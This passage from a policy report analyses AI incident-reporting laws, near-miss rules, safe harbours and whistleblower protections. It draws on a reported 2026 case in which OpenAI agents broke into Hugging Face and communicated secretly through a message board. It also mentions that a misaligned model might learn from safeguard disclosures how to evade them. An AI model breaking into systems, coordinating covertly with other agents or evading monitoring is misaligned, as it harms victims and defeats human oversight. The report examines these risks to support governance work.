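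A shorter deadline would not have made OpenAI disclose its agents' role in the attack sooner. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day, before either a 72-hour or a 15-day limit would have expired. The message board that an OpenAI team had seen around 26 May mattered more. If the law had covered near misses in training, OpenAI would have had to report the board by about 29 May under a 72-hour limit or about 10 June under a 15-day limit, in either case before agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

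An official reading that report might not have understood what the board meant. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to decide whether it was reportable, so the team that found it would have had to tell somebody else. A legal duty could help with escalation inside a company even if the government does nothing with the report. OpenAI already had internal rules that should have done the same. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had incident plans specific to AI safety, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. A law adds a penalty for ignoring the threshold, up to $1 million per violation in California. However, it still depends on the finder recognising that the law might cover an odd note on a software server.

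### Proposals to cover near misses and internal use

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI recommended changes to the American and European rules. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of that summer's incidents from researchers, companies and government testers, even though reporting laws already existed. GovAI wants the laws to cover near misses and incidents in training, evaluation or internal use. Sufficiently serious incidents would lead to an independent investigation, which the EU does not currently require. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to identify whose agent took an action, and plan repairs and have them checked. Governments would make sure that lessons reached the whole industry and try out legal protection for companies that report early.

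If the agents had been reliably identifiable, the German wiki's moderators could have complained to OpenAI in June, when they began deleting the agents' pages. A duty to share lessons would also have made Anthropic's search depend less on OpenAI's choice to publish.

Critics of broader rules worry that they would be costly and produce too many reports. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 because the law responds to demonstrated risks and leaves companies room to experiment. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' industry body, warns that if governments confuse incident reporting with information sharing, the resulting systems may be "too broad to be actionable". Wohlstetter's work on Pearl Harbor supports the concern about too many reports, since extra reports make the important ones harder to find.

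The volume of reports could be manageable. METR documented 44 incidents in its assessment of four companies in early 2026. If companies reported that many every month, officials would receive only about a sixtieth of what NASA handled in March 1996. But a loose definition of an incident could produce far more reports. Anthropic's widest search initially flagged millions of transcripts, almost all of them unimportant. A usable rule would probably list specific behaviours, such as agents reaching a forbidden network or communicating secretly, instead of requiring reports of anything unusual.

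In a survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 70% and 91% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that telling relevant parties about incidents, near misses and security threats would reduce the risk. They were judging the general idea, not a law with deadlines and fines.

A near-miss rule still relies on someone noticing the near miss. Regular disclosure about how a company uses its models could reveal a weakness before anything happens. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but it doesn't specify what the summaries should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions about a model's capabilities, its uses,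 the safeguards around it and the company's internal rules. They include how long the model works without human direction, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and which worrying behaviours the company monitors and what it will do if it sees one.

They also ask roughly how many employees can use an internal model and how senior they are. The answer would give a regulator some idea of how few people could notice a problem. Before July 2026, a detailed answer about monitoring could have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring of its evaluations, while a general statement that the company monitored its internal models would have concealed it.

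Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure could reveal a company's research strategy, and that news of a company moving computing power to internal research might push rivals to hurry. A misaligned model could also learn from a description of its safeguards how to evade them. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. That deals with most of the commercial objections, but the people who receive the details would need the time and skill to question them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter* warned in a statement published with it that at the European Commission's AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

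At a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a pilot for sharing incident information across borders. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and on what information to exchange, then test ways to exchange it securely. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he compared this to aviation. Wong also noted that businesses and governments that use AI see failures and near misses, which may fall outside existing reporting rules. Including their reports would help in cases like the attack that Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. But governments can exchange only the reports they receive, so a pilot would leave out most near misses inside AI companies unless developers also took part or national laws changed.

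Companies can also publish near misses voluntarily. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced the disclosure framework it had promised after the German wiki became known, and released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. This is more than SB 53 requires, though OpenAI still decides what qualifies for disclosure.

### Safe harbours

A reporting duty could make companies less willing to investigate themselves. Under SB 53, the deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer can avoid having to report by not looking for incidents.

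An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that searching old transcripts costs a company 1 unit and has a 50% chance of revealing an unknown break-in. Fixing the fault is worth 6 units to the company. With no duty to report, the search is worth

0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2 units.

If the company must report what it finds, and expects 8 units of lawsuits and bad publicity, the search is worth

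0.5 × (6 − 8) − 1 = −2 units,

so it does not look. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting to 3 units, the search would be worth half a unit and the company would go ahead. The example leaves out the chance that a victim discovers the break-in anyway, which makes searching more attractive.

There is no public evidence that a developer has refused to search for this reason, and Anthropic both searched and published. But lawyers at other companies will have noticed that after OpenAI disclosed the attack, California's attorney general announced an investigation, as Mission Local reported, and the state sued in November. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found a similar tension when they compared reporting systems in nine industries. Few systems try both to help everyone learn and to hold someone responsible, because people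 who fear fines do not volunteer information. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

The AI laws mostly combine the roles of reading reports and enforcing the law, and none of the four below separates them as NASA's system does. In Illinois, reports go directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for penalties under the act. California's emergency office may pass reports to other state agencies, and New York's office must consider sending them to the Attorney General. In Europe, the AI Office receives reports and helps enforce the law.

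A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports in good faith. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends one to overcome developers' fear of liability. IAPS also suggests that developers joining a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. The EU's code offers only limited protection of this kind. It states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but an official could still act on what the report describes. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, questions whether even the no-admission principle will hold in practice.

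The aviation precedent supports only a limited safe harbour. It protects individual pilots, who are usually on board if something goes wrong and gain little from taking risks. An AI company might save money by testing carelessly, then report each accident to avoid punishment. The FAA excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, and an AI safe harbour could do the same. It might cover near misses that a company reports promptly, while leaving victims such as Hugging Face free to sue over break-ins.

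Governments could also require developers to monitor certain activities and keep the transcripts, which would make not knowing about an incident a weaker excuse. GovAI's proposal on preserving data would support this, because investigators could later check what a company should have noticed. The requirement would suit large developers better than small ones, which may not be able to afford much monitoring.

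### When escalation fails

Staff may know about a danger that their managers will not report. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk with boards, regulators and independent experts.

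SB 53 grants part of that request. A developer may not use any rule, policy or contract to stop a covered employee from telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the disclosure, and share disclosures with directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

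These protections seem to override project clearances in the most serious cases. An employee may tell any colleague who has authority over them, and the law does not require that colleague to have clearance for the project. Illinois has nearly identical provisions, but New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. The leaders of the EU code's safety chapter recommended a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers, and the AI Office opened one in November 2025.

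The American protections would have done little to help the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May. SB 53 covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might exclude a researcher who came across the board by chance. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Even a covered employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe there was a danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, which would have been hard to show in May, when the agents were leaving each other requests for files.

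SB 53 also protects disclosures to officials and colleagues, but not to journalists, so the OpenAI employees who told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the German wiki could not have relied on it.
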